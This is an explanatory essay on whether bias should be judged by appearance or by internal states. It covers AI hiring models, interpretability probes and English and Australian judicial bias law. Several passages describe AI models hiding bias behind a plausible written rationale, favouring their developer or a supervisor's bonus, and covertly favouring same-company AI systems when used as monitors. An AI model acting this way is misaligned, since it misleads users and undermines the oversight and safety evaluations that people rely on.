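# Judging bias in AI systems by outward appearance or by internal states

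## What is being compared?

A decision-maker is biased when they lean towards or against an outcome for a reason that should play no part in the decision, such as friendship, race, or a conclusion reached before the hearing. Nobody can observe another person's thoughts, so common-law courts (those of England and of the countries whose law descends from England's) mostly use an appearance standard. Under this standard, when a litigant objects to a judge, the court considers what a reasonable and informed member of the public would make of the situation, and makes no finding about the judge's mind. Artificial intelligence systems now make or shape many decisions about people, but engineers can record the computations inside these systems and change them to see what happens. One can therefore judge an AI system by its outward appearance, as courts judge judges, or by its internal states, and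 the two approaches sometimes give different answers.

### An example from hiring

Suppose a company uses a language model to screen job applications. A language model is a program trained on very large amounts of text to continue whatever text it receives; chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on such models. This one receives a job description and a résumé, and outputs yes or no on whether the applicant should get an interview. The company checks the results and finds that Black and white applicants pass at about the same rate, and that swapping the name on a résumé does not change the output. Then an engineer inspects the model's internal computations and finds a quantity that works like an estimate of the applicant's competence. This estimate changes with the applicant's race, even when the degree and years of experience are the same.

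This scenario is plausible. Karvonen and Marks (2025) note in *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* that employers increasingly use language models in hiring, and Fuentes and Mueller (2026) built a similar experiment in *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* A latent bias is a difference between groups that exists in a model's internals but does not show in its ordinary outputs.

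There is a decent case that the model is not biased. As far as anyone can tell, no applicant lost an interview because of race, so someone who thinks of bias as something done to people will struggle to name a victim. Fuentes and Mueller would disagree. They count a model as biased when attributes irrelevant to competence inform its internal reasoning about what a person can do. An attribute is irrelevant if it should not change a rational assessor's estimate once profession and education are held constant. The even pass rates do not rule out bias of this kind. This definition will appeal more to someone who worries about next month's applications, which may not resemble the ones the company checked.

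The choice of standard is also partly a choice of who can apply it. A rejected applicant knows only her own result. The employer can see everyone's results and run tests. Usually only the developer, or someone the developer lets in, can examine the model's internals. The people best placed to look are therefore often the people under suspicion. In early 2024, Casper, Kolt and colleagues observed in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* that developers themselves carried out most evaluations of proprietary systems. Courts have a similar problem. According to the Australian Law Reform Commission's *The Law on Judicial Bias* (2020), when a litigant accuses a judge of bias in much of the common-law world, that judge is the first to rule on the accusation.

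### Circumstances, outputs and internals

Evidence of bias can come from a decision-maker's circumstances, outputs or internals. For a hiring model, the circumstances include who built it, who gains if certain applicants get through, and what ties the developer has to any of them. If the developer also sells a training course, and some applicants are graduates of it, that would be a reason for concern even before the model had screened anyone. Outputs are what the model says or decides, and internals are the computations that lead from the résumé to the answer.

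Casper and colleagues sort an auditor's possible access in a similar way. With black-box access, the auditor can send inputs to a system and study the outputs. White-box access also lets the auditor inspect the system's internal workings. Outside-the-box access covers documentation, source code, training data, deployment details and the developer's own test findings. This last category only partly overlaps with circumstances, because it mostly concerns how a system was made, and a court would also want to know who profits from the system.

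In the English test, the fair-minded observer, an imagined member of the public, judges mainly from circumstances. Oxford University Press' *Impartiality and independence* summarises *Porter v Magill* (2001), in which Lord Hope asked whether this observer would see "a real possibility that the tribunal was biased". The Australian Law Reform Commission lists the usual grounds for such a worry. The judge may have an interest in the outcome, such as shares in a company that is suing, or an association with one side, such as a family tie. The judge may also have learned something prejudicial that is not in evidence. The judge's conduct can be a ground too, but it fits less neatly under circumstances because it includes what the judge says in the courtroom, which is a kind of output.

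Courts have treated a judge's record of rulings differently. In the Australian immigration case *ALA15*, the applicant produced statistics on 254 migration matters the judge had decided, and pointed out that the judge had not ruled for an applicant in any contested case. The argument failed, and the Commission knew of no Australian case up to late 2020 in which a similar one had succeeded, though it notes that these decisions have been criticised.

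An output test does what that applicant was trying to do, and an auditor can do it far better with a language model. The auditor can change only the name on a résumé, compare the model's answers, and repeat this for thousands of résumés. Nobody can put a judge through the same trial a thousand times with different litigants. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that auditors need at least black-box access, because it yields concrete evidence about the particular system and doesn't require them to understand how it works inside.

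So an appearance standard and an output test are both outward, but they can give opposite results. The vendor with the training course might supply a model whose decisions are perfectly even, while a vendor with no stake in any applicant might supply one that marks down half of them, without intending or knowing it. An observer who knew only the vendors' circumstances would worry about the first vendor rather than the second.

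Internal evidence comes from the numbers a language model computes while it processes text. The model first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists pass through a stack of layers. Each layer computes new lists from the old ones, mixing in information from other tokens, using a large set of numbers called weights that the model learned in training. A list computed at one layer is called an activation. The model uses the activations at the last layer to compute a probability for every token that might come next. The program picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. For the hiring model, the tokens that matter are "yes" and "no", so a difference in activations halfway up the stack may not affect the answer, for example because it is too small to change a yes to a no.

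Activations are numbers, and researchers need some way to interpret them. One tool is the probe, a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations. To build a probe for gender, a researcher would record the model's activations for several thousand résumés whose writers' gender is known, train the classifier on most of them and test it on the rest. If it is right much more often than chance, the activations contain information about gender, but the model may not use it. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), stresses that a probe by itself identifies only what can be decoded.

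To learn whether the information does any work, researchers turn to an intervention: they deliberately change the activations and see whether the output changes. Fuentes and Mueller's competence estimate shows how the steps fit together. They averaged a model's activations over sentences that an expert might say ("I've studied this topic in depth for years") and subtracted the average over sentences that a beginner might say. The result is a direction, and the further an activation lies along it, the higher the estimate. They could then add some of that direction to the model's activations, or take some away, and watch the hiring decisions. "Estimate" is a convenient word for this, but a slightly dangerous one. It names a number that researchers constructed and then tested to see whether it behaves like a competence rating. It does not require that the model hold an opinion about anyone.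 (Barez and colleagues keep the word "mechanistic" for analysis that includes interventions. Internal evidence is the wider term and takes in probes as well.)

Many current models write out their reasoning in ordinary language before they answer. The model produces this reasoning token by token, just as it produces the answer, so it belongs with the outputs rather than the internal states. For some commercial models, outsiders see only a summary of it. If the hiring model writes that it considered only experience and qualifications, that statement may not reflect what influenced its decision. *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026) calls the influence of a model's values on an answer covert if a user who took the model's statements at face value would wrongly believe the answer to be unbiased.

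The closest courtroom equivalent to a model's account of itself is a judge's own statement. New Law Journal's *Judiciary bias* (2008), a digest of the House of Lords' decision in *Helow*, explains that a court may consider a judge's statement about what he knew at the time and need not accept it at face value, but that nobody may cross-examine the judge on it. A model has no such protection, so an auditor can check its account by rerunning the case with one detail changed or by looking at the activations.

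### Three meanings of bias

People who argue about AI bias are often arguing about different things. In the hiring example, the complaint is unequal treatment of groups, or something close to it.

A different complaint is partiality towards a party, as when a judge owns shares in the company that is suing. With an AI system, the party might be the developer. In *Corporate Loyalty*, Finke and Casper (2026) describe a technology as neutral if it does not further its manufacturer's goals beyond the ordinary bargain between manufacturer and user. They point out that the profit motive gives AI companies an incentive to design models that protect the company's reputation. The party might also be the human supervisor to whom the model reports. *Loyalty Capture* (2026) uses its title phrase for cases where a model's recommendations lean towards the supervisor's personal interests, though nobody told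 it to favour them. For example, a screening model might lower its standards on Thursday because the recruiter supervising it earns a bonus for every post filled by Friday. That model would be biased even if every racial group fared equally well.

A judge can also be biased by prejudging an issue, which means being so committed to a conclusion that no argument could change it. The law still allows judges to have prior views, and the Australian Law Reform Commission quotes with approval the idea that a judge needs an open mind but not an empty one. A hiring model would do something comparable to prejudging if it rejected everyone with a gap in their employment history, whatever explanation they gave. Political slant in chatbots is less similar. The US Office of Management and Budget's *Increasing Public Trust in Artificial Intelligence Through Unbiased AI Principles* (2025) says federal agencies'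 contracts must require the language models they buy to be "neutral, nonpartisan tools". A model could fail that requirement and still change its answer when a user offered a good argument, which a judge who had prejudged the issue would not do.

Partiality usually has a visible source, such as a shareholding, a contract or a bonus. A racial disparity need not have one, since it can arise without anyone gaining from it. The fair-minded observer looks mainly at circumstances, and so has much better grounds to suspect the recruiter's model than the one in the running example.

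That example doesn't fit neatly into the legal categories either. Actual bias is partiality or prejudice that a decision-maker in fact has or acted on. The wording that the Commission cites, "some form of prejudice affecting the decision", is narrower. The hiring model's internal difference affects no decision that anyone has found, so under that wording it probably doesn't count as actual bias. Apparent bias requires only circumstances that give reasonable grounds to fear bias, whether or not there was any. Whether the model meets that test depends a lot on how much the law's imaginary "informed" observer knows, and it is not obvious how much that should be. An observer who has seen only the pass rates has little reason to fear bias, but one who has also read the engineer's findings might have much more.

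### Legitimacy, public confidence and safety

Which standard is better depends on what one wants from it. One might want legitimacy, which means having good grounds to be accepted as an authority. *When is automated decision making legitimate?*, a chapter from a textbook on fairness and machine learning, separates this from the relative treatment of groups. In the chapter, legitimacy concerns whether using an automated system for a given purpose is justifiable at all. In one example, a coach picks a track team by the colour of the runners' sneakers. Even if the coach applies the rule consistently, the runners have a grievance because the rule has nothing to do with running. A screening model could have the same problem even if it treated races even-handedly.

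Public confidence is whether people actually accept the authority. The chapter moves between the two, since it also argues that institutions need people to believe they are broadly in line with social values. But people can trust a screening tool that does not deserve it, or turn against a sound one after bad press. The fair-minded observer is supposed to protect public confidence, but the observer's verdict does not measure it. Higgins and Levy, in *What the Fair Minded Observer Really Thinks About Judicial Impartiality*, point out that judges have to imagine this observer, and that the courts have never settled whether the observer represents an ideal member of the public or an average one.

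Safety means avoiding serious harm, which for AI includes harm from a system with a hidden objective, meaning a goal or loyalty that shapes its behaviour and that it does not disclose. Partiality is the kind of bias most directly relevant here. Betley and colleagues raise the possibility that a model might be subtly biased in favour of AI systems from the same company, which would undermine its use for monitoring and safety evaluations. If a developer relies on such a model to check whether a newer one is fit for release, the bias does the most damage when nobody suspects it, whereas a court can lose public confidence over a suspicion of bias that turns out to be groundless.

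## Why do courts judge bias without asking what the judge thought?

In 1923 a motorcyclist named McCarthy collided with another vehicle, and magistrates in Sussex convicted him of dangerous driving. The other driver was also suing him over the accident. McCarthy learned only after the trial that the magistrates' acting clerk, their legal adviser, belonged to the firm of solicitors handling that claim. When the magistrates withdrew to consider their verdict, the clerk went with them and took the notes of the evidence. The magistrates swore that they had not consulted him. Lord Hewart, the Lord Chief Justice, believed them and accepted that the clerk had been careful not to mention the case, but he still quashed the conviction. In *R v Sussex Justices* (1924) he judged the matter by how things might appear, because justice must "manifestly and undoubtedly be seen to be done". The conviction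 would have survived only if McCarthy or his solicitor had known about the clerk's connection to the firm and kept quiet in the hope of an acquittal.

Lord Hewart's ruling is more radical than it looks. In *Director General Of Fair Trading v Proprietary Association Of Great Britain* (2000), known to lawyers as *Medicaments*, the Court of Appeal pointed out that a reasonable onlooker who knew all the facts, including the clerk's silence, would not have thought that he had influenced the verdict. Lord Hewart must therefore have regarded what happened behind the closed door as irrelevant. English courts later retreated from that position, then partly returned to it.

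### How the test developed

For some years after *Sussex Justices*, courts quashed decisions on a suspicion of bias, sometimes a fanciful one. The court in *Camborne Justices* (1954), another case about a clerk, reacted against this. The clerk belonged to the county council that was prosecuting, but not to the committee responsible, and he joined the magistrates only to advise on a point of law. The court let the conviction stand. It required a "real likelihood" of bias, and complained that people were citing Lord Hewart to attack decisions "upon the flimsiest pretexts of bias". It feared that if this went on, the appearance of justice would seem to matter more than justice itself.

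In 1968 the Court of Appeal moved back towards Lord Hewart's approach. In *Metropolitan Properties v Lannon* it set aside a rent committee's decision because the chairman, a solicitor, had advised tenants in a comparable block of flats. The committee had fixed rents well below even the figure the tenants' own expert suggested. Lord Denning said that a chairman "as impartial as could be" must still stand aside if right-minded people would think there was a real likelihood of bias. He did not find that this chairman had favoured anyone.

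The House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, tried to settle the matter in *R v Gough* (1993). Robert Gough was appealing against his conviction for conspiring with his brother to commit robbery, because one of the jurors was the brother's next-door neighbour. Lord Goff, who gave the main speech, laid down a single test for magistrates, jurors, arbitrators and others who decide cases. The court should find out the relevant circumstances and then decide for itself whether there was "a real danger of bias". He saw no need to imagine an observer, partly because the court would often know things that nobody in the courtroom could have known. Lord Woolf added that McCarthy's conviction should have stood on this test if Lord Hewart had actually found, and not merely assumed, that the magistrates' decision was untainted.

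*Gough* brought the English test close to an inquiry into fact. Judges still did not have to find that anyone was biased, but they estimated the chance of bias from everything they had learned. The High Court of Australia declined to follow *Gough* in *Webb v The Queen* (1994). Two of its judges, Mason and McHugh, held that the deciding consideration was "the court's view of the public's view, not the court's own view". They objected that the *Gough* test would depend heavily on whether the judge accepted an explanation, and would give too little weight to how the incident looked to the public.

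English courts had to reconsider how they judged bias when the Human Rights Act came into force on 2 October 2000, because it required them to take account of decisions of the European Court of Human Rights in Strasbourg. On the same day, a trial began in London over whether the makers of over-the-counter medicines could keep controlling shop prices. In the fifth week, Dr Penelope Rowlatt, an economist and one of the three members of the court, telephoned a consultancy, Frontier Economics, to ask about a part-time job. One of Frontier's directors was a principal expert witness for the Director General of Fair Trading, who wanted to end the price controls. Dr Rowlatt said she had forgotten this and realised there might be a problem only when the person on the telephone mentioned the director's name. She told the presiding judge at the first opportunity. Frontier then wrote that it had no vacancies,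 and she offered to promise not to join the firm for two years or longer.

The trade associations on the other side asked Dr Rowlatt to stand down. The trial court, of which she was still a member, refused. It found it more credible that she had forgotten Frontier's role than that she had applied knowingly and then reported herself. The Court of Appeal held that the trial court should have considered what impression her conduct, including her explanation, would make on a fair-minded observer, rather than try to decide whether she was telling the truth. That observer would find it hard to believe that she had remembered Frontier's role and telephoned anyway, but equally hard to believe that an economist on the case had forgotten it. The observer would also worry that she rated Frontier's experts too highly, or still hoped to work there. All three members had to stand down, which wasted nearly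 six weeks of trial and the reading of some 170 bundles of documents.

*Medicaments* brought the fair-minded observer into English law through what the court called a "modest adjustment" of *Gough*. The court still gathers all the circumstances itself, but it then considers what the observer would conclude from them. The House of Lords approved this in *Porter v Magill* (2001) and dropped the phrase "real danger". Under Lord Hope's formula, which Drystone Chambers (2023) quotes, a court must decide whether "the fair-minded and informed observer" would look at the facts and see bias as a real possibility.

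The person suspected of bias in *Porter* was an auditor investigating Dame Shirley Porter, the leader of Westminster City Council. Oxford University Press describes her policy as selling council houses in marginal wards so that more Conservative voters would live there. Partway through the investigation, the auditor announced his provisional findings at a press conference, which Lord Hope called an error of judgment and an exercise in self-promotion. An informed observer would have noticed that the auditor took care to tell the press that his findings were provisional, and would not have thought bias a real possibility, though a casual observer might well have suspected it. Lord Hope gave no weight to the auditor's own insistence that he was unbiased.

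### Australia and Strasbourg

Australian courts use the "double might" test. In *Ebner v Official Trustee in Bankruptcy* (2000), the High Court of Australia held that a judge must stand aside if a fair-minded onlooker without legal training might reasonably fear that the judge "might not bring an impartial mind" to the case. The first "might" concerns what the observer would think, and the second concerns what the judge would do. Lord Hope's formula requires that the observer *would* conclude there was a real possibility of bias, so the Australian test is easier to satisfy on its wording. This difference may not often change the result. The Court of Appeal in *Medicaments* thought its own version was in effect the same as the test in most of the Commonwealth.

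*Ebner* also requires an objector who points to a shareholding or a friendship to explain how it might lead the judge to decide the case on something other than its merits.

The Strasbourg court, which enforces the right to an independent and impartial tribunal under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights, separates two inquiries that English judges tend to combine. In *Piersack v Belgium* (1982) it described a subjective approach, which tries to establish what a particular judge personally believed, and an objective approach, which considers whether the judge offered "guarantees sufficient to exclude any legitimate doubt". Under the subjective approach, the court presumes that a judge is impartial until somebody proves otherwise. Piersack, whom a Belgian court had convicted of murder, did not challenge the presiding judge's personal impartiality and even praised it. But he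 won under the objective approach because the judge had earlier headed the section of the prosecutor's office that prosecuted Piersack. The court did not think it needed to determine exactly how large a part the judge had played.

The Strasbourg court used to be less willing to decide cases on appearances alone. In *Delcourt v Belgium* (1970), a member of the public prosecutor's department had joined the judges of Belgium's highest court in private while they considered an appeal. The Strasbourg court accepted that this might trouble a litigant, but it examined what the department actually did at that level, found that it acted as a neutral adviser, and saw no breach. About two decades later, in *Borgers v Belgium*, it effectively reversed that decision, citing the greater importance its case law now gave to appearances and the public's increased sensitivity to fairness. Under an appearance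 standard, an arrangement can become unlawful because people have come to see it differently, which is slightly uncomfortable.

### Proved bias still ends the case

A judge's actual bias still matters in law, even though a litigant does not have to prove it. Lord Goff said in *Gough* that if someone proves actual bias, "that is an end of the case". The Court of Appeal in *Locabail (U.K.) Ltd v Bayfield Properties Ltd* (1999) said that such proof gives the litigant "irresistible grounds" for objecting beforehand or for having the judgment set aside. The Strasbourg cases lead to the same result.

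This approach also makes things easier for litigants, because actual bias is very hard to prove. In *Locabail*, the Court of Appeal explained that the common law protects people who can show a real danger of bias by not requiring them to prove the bias itself. Litigants who try to prove actual bias and fail can still win. In *De Cubber v Belgium* (1984), the applicant complained that one of his trial judges had earlier been the investigating judge in the same case. He also alleged that this judge was hostile and had arranged to be assigned his cases. The Strasbourg court found no evidence of either, but it still found a breach of Article 6 because the judge had held both roles.

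A judge with a direct financial interest in the outcome of a case is automatically disqualified, whatever he thought and however the case would look to an observer. The classic authority is *Dimes v Grand Junction Canal* (1852), in which the Lord Chancellor, Lord Cottenham, had ruled in favour of a canal company while owning a substantial number of its shares. The House of Lords set his decrees aside, although Lord Campbell remarked that nobody could suppose the shares had influenced him at all. The House then considered the dispute afresh and decided it the same way. Courts now make an exception for interests so small that they could not affect the decision, but disqualify the judge if in doubt.

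### Why not simply find out?

Courts do not look for actual bias, even though proof of it settles the matter. In *Gough*, Lord Goff remarked that a layman might well wonder why the court does not just inquire whether the person was biased, and he gave several reasons for this.

One reason is that it is difficult to find out what a magistrate or juror was thinking, and judges have thought it undesirable to try. The difficulty is a weak reason on its own, since criminal courts decide every day what defendants intended. The second objection is more specific to judging. English courts have long refused to look into what jurors thought during their deliberations, and Lord Woolf gave a similar reason for not inquiring into what judges thought, which is that judicial decision-making is confidential.

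Lord Goff's next reason was that bias can be unconscious. He took this from Lord Justice Devlin's judgment in the *Barnsley* case of 1960. A co-operative society had applied to a bench of licensing magistrates who were all members of the society, except for one woman whose husband was a member. Devlin observed that a magistrate in that position might honestly say that his interest had not affected him, and be mistaken, so questioning him would be pointless. This seems the strongest of the reasons based on evidence, but it is an argument against relying on what people report about themselves. It would have less force against another way of finding out what had influenced them, which the courts did not have.

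Lord Goff also held that public confidence in the courts matters in its own right, a reason that would hold even if courts could read minds perfectly. Lord Denning had warned in *Lannon* that the courts lose the public's trust if sensible people leave a hearing convinced that the judge favoured one side. In *Davidson v Scottish Ministers* (2004), which Oxford University Press summarises, a prisoner asked a court to order the Scottish Ministers to transfer him. One of the judges, Lord Hardie, had advised the House of Lords, when he was a government law officer, that courts would not be able to make such orders against the Ministers. The court refused the order on that ground. The House of Lords quashed the decision, although there was no reason to think that it was unfair and Lord Hardie had presumably told Parliament what he believed the law to be.

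Concern for public confidence also lets courts deal with arrangements in which no particular person has done anything wrong. In *Lawal v. Northern Spirit Ltd* (2003), the House of Lords considered senior barristers who sat part-time as judges in the Employment Appeal Tribunal and also appeared there as advocates, sometimes before lay members they had sat with. Mr Lawal objected that these lay members might give extra weight to the arguments of a barrister they were used to following on points of law. Nobody alleged actual bias, and the lay members who finally heard his appeal had never sat with the barrister in question, so there was nobody whose thinking the court could have examined for this bias. The House instead ruled on the practice itself. It treated the public's perception of possible unconscious bias as "the key" and held that the practice should stop.

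In *Webb*, Justice Deane of the High Court of Australia added that when an appeal court finds a real danger that a named juror or judge was biased, it damages that person's reputation, however gently it words the finding. The person is usually not a party to the appeal, and nobody has investigated what he or she thought. A court that relies on the observer can say that the situation looked wrong without judging the person's character. In *Medicaments*, the Court of Appeal found this reason especially persuasive where a judge has to rule on an objection to himself. It is invidious to make him assess the danger that he is biased, but he can reasonably say how his position would look to someone else.

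The protection is only partial. Dr Rowlatt probably did not enjoy reading that a fair-minded person would doubt her explanation. But the fair-minded observer test does make it easier for a judge to withdraw early, because the judge can do so without admitting to bias.

### What may a judge say about it?

A judge may tell the court what he knew, without being cross-examined, but the court will ignore anything he says about how that knowledge affected his mind. This rule comes from *Locabail*, and Lord Mance restated it in the House of Lords' *Helow v Secretary of State for the Home Department* (2008).

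The distinction between what a judge knew and how it affected him follows from Devlin's point. Other people can check to some extent whether a judge knew that a witness worked for a certain firm, for instance by looking at what was in the papers he had to read and asking how likely he was to miss it. But he could be sincerely wrong about whether the knowledge swayed him, and no document will show whether it did.

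The ban on cross-examining judges has a different basis. In *Locabail* the Court of Appeal said that the law does not allow a judge to be questioned about outside influences on his mind. Lord Woolf's point about confidentiality is probably the best justification. The ban also has a practical purpose, since without it any losing litigant could try to call the judge as a witness. But it also means that nobody can properly test the judge's statement, which is a good reason not to treat it as conclusive.

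Sometimes a court believes the judge but suspects that the public would not. The Court of Appeal in *Medicaments* thought the observer was most useful in such cases. It is unpleasant for one judge to doubt another's word, but less unpleasant to say that an onlooker might have trouble accepting it.

In *Helow* the judge made no statement, and it seems nobody had asked her for one. Fatima Helow, a Palestinian, had sought asylum in the UK, partly because she said her involvement in a Belgian lawsuit against the Israeli prime minister Ariel Sharon had put her at risk. A Scottish judge, Lady Cosgrove, rejected her petition. Ms Helow's lawyers then discovered that the judge belonged to an association of Jewish lawyers whose magazine had printed some fiercely pro-Israeli pieces, including speeches by the association's president. The lawyers did not criticise the judge's reasons for her decision.

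The House of Lords had to work from the public record, which showed only that Lady Cosgrove was a member and had welcomed guests at the opening of the Scottish branch in 1997. Lord Hope said he would readily have found apparent bias if she had adopted the views in question by word or deed. Because she had not, the observer would not attribute them to her. The appeal failed, though Lord Walker agreed less readily than his colleagues and warned against treating the judicial oath as a cure for everything. So the judges did care, in a way, about what Lady Cosgrove thought of the conflict, but they judged it by what she had said and done in public.

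### What should the observer know about the juror?

In *Helow* Lord Hope described the observer as someone who reserves judgment until she has understood both sides, and who reads the article as well as the headline. She sounds rather like a judge, and Groves (2009), in *The Rule Against Bias*, asks whether she is little more than the court in disguise. Lakin (2025), in *Making Moral Sense of the Law on Bias*, argues that the decisions make better sense as judges' assessments of actual unfairness. Even if we accept that the observer is distinct from the court, it is not clear whether she should know the private facts that a court uncovers, a question that matters in cases like that of the juror in *Gough*.

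Mrs Smith had lived next door to Robert Gough's brother David for two years. According to the prosecution, the brothers had committed a series of armed robberies together, but the evidence against David was too weak to try him. Even so, the jurors had a police photograph of him and heard a statement from his wife about her car, which included her address. The car must have stood outside Mrs Smith's house for months. After the judge sentenced Robert to fifteen years, David began shouting in court, and Mrs Smith recognised him.

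She later swore that she had not realised during the trial that the defendant was her neighbour's brother. She knew the neighbour, David Stephen Gough, as Steve, and she did not recognise the photograph. When she heard the address, she wondered whether Steve could be David Gough, but decided that he could not be, because he was called Steve. She also swore that having David as a neighbour had not influenced her thinking as a juror. Under the *Locabail* rule, a court would ignore this last statement, because it concerns the effect on her thinking, but could consider the others.

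Robert Gough's lawyer accepted that the juror, Mrs Smith, was telling the truth when she said she had been unaware of the connection. He argued that the conviction should be quashed anyway, because a fair-minded observer would not believe her. In 1992 the Court of Appeal saw that the answer under this test depended on what the observer knew. If he knew that Mrs Smith had been unaware of the connection, he would surely think the trial fair. But the judges saw force in the argument that he would not accept her story, so they declined to assume he knew it was true. That reasoning might well have won Gough his appeal, but the court went on to hold that the right test in jury cases was whether there was a real danger of bias, and his lawyer conceded that he must lose on that test. The House of Lords upheld the result.

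Both answers to the question have an awkward consequence. If the observer knows everything the court knows, including what was in the juror's mind, it is hard to see how her conclusion could differ from the court's. The Court of Appeal made much the same point in *Medicaments* when it said that the "real danger" test and the observer test should give the same result unless the court uses facts the observer lacks. But if she does not know these things, a court might have to undo a fifteen-year sentence for armed robbery because of a suspicion that both sides agree is false.

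Paragraph 86 of *Medicaments* offers a compromise. The observer considers any explanation the judge or juror gives about what they knew. If the person objecting accepts the explanation, the court can treat it as accurate. If not, the observer weighs it with the other circumstances, and the court does not rule on whether it is true. Gough's lawyer had accepted Mrs Smith's explanation, so under this approach the observer would treat it as fact and the appeal would still fail. Had he disputed it, the court would have had to allow for an observer who did not necessarily believe her.

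The photograph, the address and the moment when Mrs Smith wondered would give such an observer some reason to doubt. A weak explanation can add to that doubt. In *Medicaments*, the Court of Appeal thought Dr Rowlatt's account would increase the observer's concerns because it was so hard to accept.

The compromise spares courts from deciding whether a colleague or a juror is lying, which was much of the reason for having an observer. Its weakness is that two jurors could give identical, equally truthful accounts, and one verdict might stand while the other fell because only one defence lawyer accepted the juror's account. Paragraph 86 gives defence lawyers every reason not to accept it. The rule also fits poorly with McCarthy's case, where this line of law began. If McCarthy had accepted that the clerk said nothing, a modern observer would know it too, and his conviction would probably stand.

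## Does judging by appearance earn public confidence?

Courts defend the appearance standard mainly by saying that it protects public confidence. That is partly a claim about what people think, but for most of the standard's history judges made it without asking the public. In February 2019, Higgins and Levy ran what they believe to be the first survey of its kind. The polling company Survation surveyed 1,028 people in the UK and 1,036 in Australia, and weighted the answers to match each country's adult population. In both countries, people wanted to disqualify judges much more often than the courts do.

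### What the public would do

Most questions described a situation in one sentence and asked whether the judge should be allowed to hear the case or be disqualified. The table gives a selection of the answers, and the remaining respondents said "don't know".

| The judge... | UK: disqualify | UK: allow | Australia: disqualify | Australia: allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| owns shares in a company in the case | 74% | 16% | 79% | 14% |
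| belongs to a pension fund that owns such shares | 63% | 24% | 60% | 29% |
| has a mortgage or insurance policy with a company in the case | 55% | 31% | 61% | 29% |
| criticised one side at an early hearing | 60% | 23% | 61% | 22% |
| took free legal services, during the case, from one side's law firm | 53% | 27% | 58% | 23% |
| attended a political party's fundraiser, and the case concerns its rivals | 50% | 33% | 51% | 33% |
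| ruled against a tobacco company on the same issue in an earlier case | 38% | 45% | 32% | 52% |
| went to the same school as one of the parties | 24% | 62% | 17% | 70% |

People were strictest about money. Majorities would disqualify a judge for having a mortgage with a bank that was in the case, although nothing in the question suggested that the outcome could affect the mortgage. English courts overlook interests too small to matter, and more than a third of respondents in each country agreed that an investment should count only above some minimum. But about two-thirds of the British respondents who agreed set that minimum below £5,000.

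Some of the survey questions came from real cases. In *Taylor v Lawrence* (2002), a law firm acting for one side helped the judge with his will, free of charge, between the hearing and the judgment. The Court of Appeal found it "unthinkable" that an informed observer would suspect him of favouring the firm's client. More than half of the respondents would disqualify a judge in roughly that position. However, they did not know that the work concerned a will, or that the court believed the judge when he said he had not expected it to be free. The fundraiser question was inspired by Dyson Heydon, who was running a public inquiry into Australian trade unions in 2015. He agreed to give a lecture at an event that raised money for the unions' political opponents, but withdrew after public criticism. The survey described less favourable facts, because its judge had attended the fundraiser.

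One-sentence questions leave out a lot, so Higgins and Levy sometimes added a fact and asked again, as they did with a question based on *Helow*, the asylum case in which the judge belonged to an association of Jewish lawyers. At first, 61% of British and 66% of Australian respondents would have disqualified a judge whose fellow members had criticised Palestinian activists. Higgins and Levy then asked these respondents to suppose there was no evidence that the judge shared the members' views, which was roughly the ground on which the House of Lords had decided the case. Slightly under a quarter of them would now let the judge sit, while about 60% still favoured disqualification. In the British sample as a whole, that left 38% for disqualification and 36% against. The effect of fuller information could be larger or smaller than this, because only people who had chosen disqualification got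 the extra fact, and those who had accepted the judge were given no new fact that might have worried them.

Even fewer people changed their minds because of the expense. Of those who would disqualify a judge for criticising a party at an early hearing, or for making personal remarks about a party, only 19% in each country would accept the judge after learning that a replacement would cost more.

The tobacco question was the only one on which the public was more relaxed than the judges. In *BATAS v Laurie* (2011), a judge had ruled in one case on whether a tobacco company deliberately destroyed documents, and the same allegation came up in the next case against the company that came before him. The High Court of Australia disqualified him by three votes to two, but just over half of the Australian respondents would have let such a judge hear the second case. They may have thought that he had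 only been doing his job in the first, and they may also not have minded much if a judge was hard on a tobacco company.

The figures show a gap between the courts and the public, but they don't show that it reduces confidence in the courts. Someone can think that a judge with a mortgage should step aside and still trust the judge who stays, or never hear of the case at all. Trust in the courts is fairly high, at least in Australia. *Without Fear or Favour* (2021) reports the results of questions that the Australian Law Reform Commission added to a national survey of social attitudes in 2020. Courts came second among the institutions people rated, behind university research centres and ahead of business, the federal parliament and the news media. Among Higgins and Levy's respondents who had been in litigation, 67% in the UK and 70% in Australia thought that their own judge had been independent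 and impartial. It is hard to know whether the appearance standard contributes to this trust, since people can trust judges for reasons unrelated to the disqualification rules.

### Whose opinion is it?

Some legal scholars would expect a gap like this, because they think the opinions attributed to the fair-minded observer are really the judges' own. Olowofoyeku (2009), in *Bias and the Informed Observer*, supports this view with *R v Abdroikov* (2007), which concerned three criminal trials with police officers or a prosecution lawyer on the jury. The judges agreed about the facts and the law, but the Court of Appeal upheld all three convictions and the House of Lords then quashed two of them by three votes to two. Across the two courts, five of the eight judges had seen no apparent bias in those two trials, but the other three prevailed. Lord Mance, one of the three, said that the disagreement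 in the House was largely about what the observer would think, and conceded that the observer is "in large measure the construct of the court".

Olowofoyeku lists what judges have said about the observer. They describe someone who is neither complacent nor unduly suspicious, never makes snap judgements, and understands the practicalities of local government. In an appeal from Brunei, the court assumed the observer knew that the Chief Justice's only remaining ambition was to retire with his good name intact. Olowofoyeku compares this figure to the Archangel Michael. He thinks the observer's knowledge grows with the difficulty of the case, because judges supply whatever facts they need to reach the result they consider right. He would prefer appeal courts to drop the observer and admit that they are giving their own assessment, as Lord Goff did in *Gough*. If courts want a lay opinion, he says,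 they should summon a jury.

His proposal is more modest than the rhetoric suggests. He does not expect it to change many results, and he accepts that a trial judge who faces an objection has to imagine how things look to somebody else. Higgins and Levy, in *Judicial Policy, Public Perception, and the Science of Decision Making*, are harsher, comparing the judge to a puppet master who asks his puppet for its opinion of him. They also argue that the English test serves two aims that can conflict. An observer meant to secure public confidence should resemble the public. To reduce the actual risk of bias, the courts should consult psychological research on how people make decisions, which they mostly don't do. Higgins and Levy would replace much of the case law with a code that lists when judges must step aside, based on measured public opinion, psychology and the practical needs of the courts.

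Robert French, then Chief Justice of Australia, accepted part of this criticism in *BATAS v Laurie*. He said that bringing in a lay observer could never disguise the fact that the court itself makes the assessment. But he thought the observer was still a useful reminder to judges to see the situation, as best they can, as people who are not judges would. He was one of the two dissenters who would have let the judge sit, which was also the view of most Australians in the survey.

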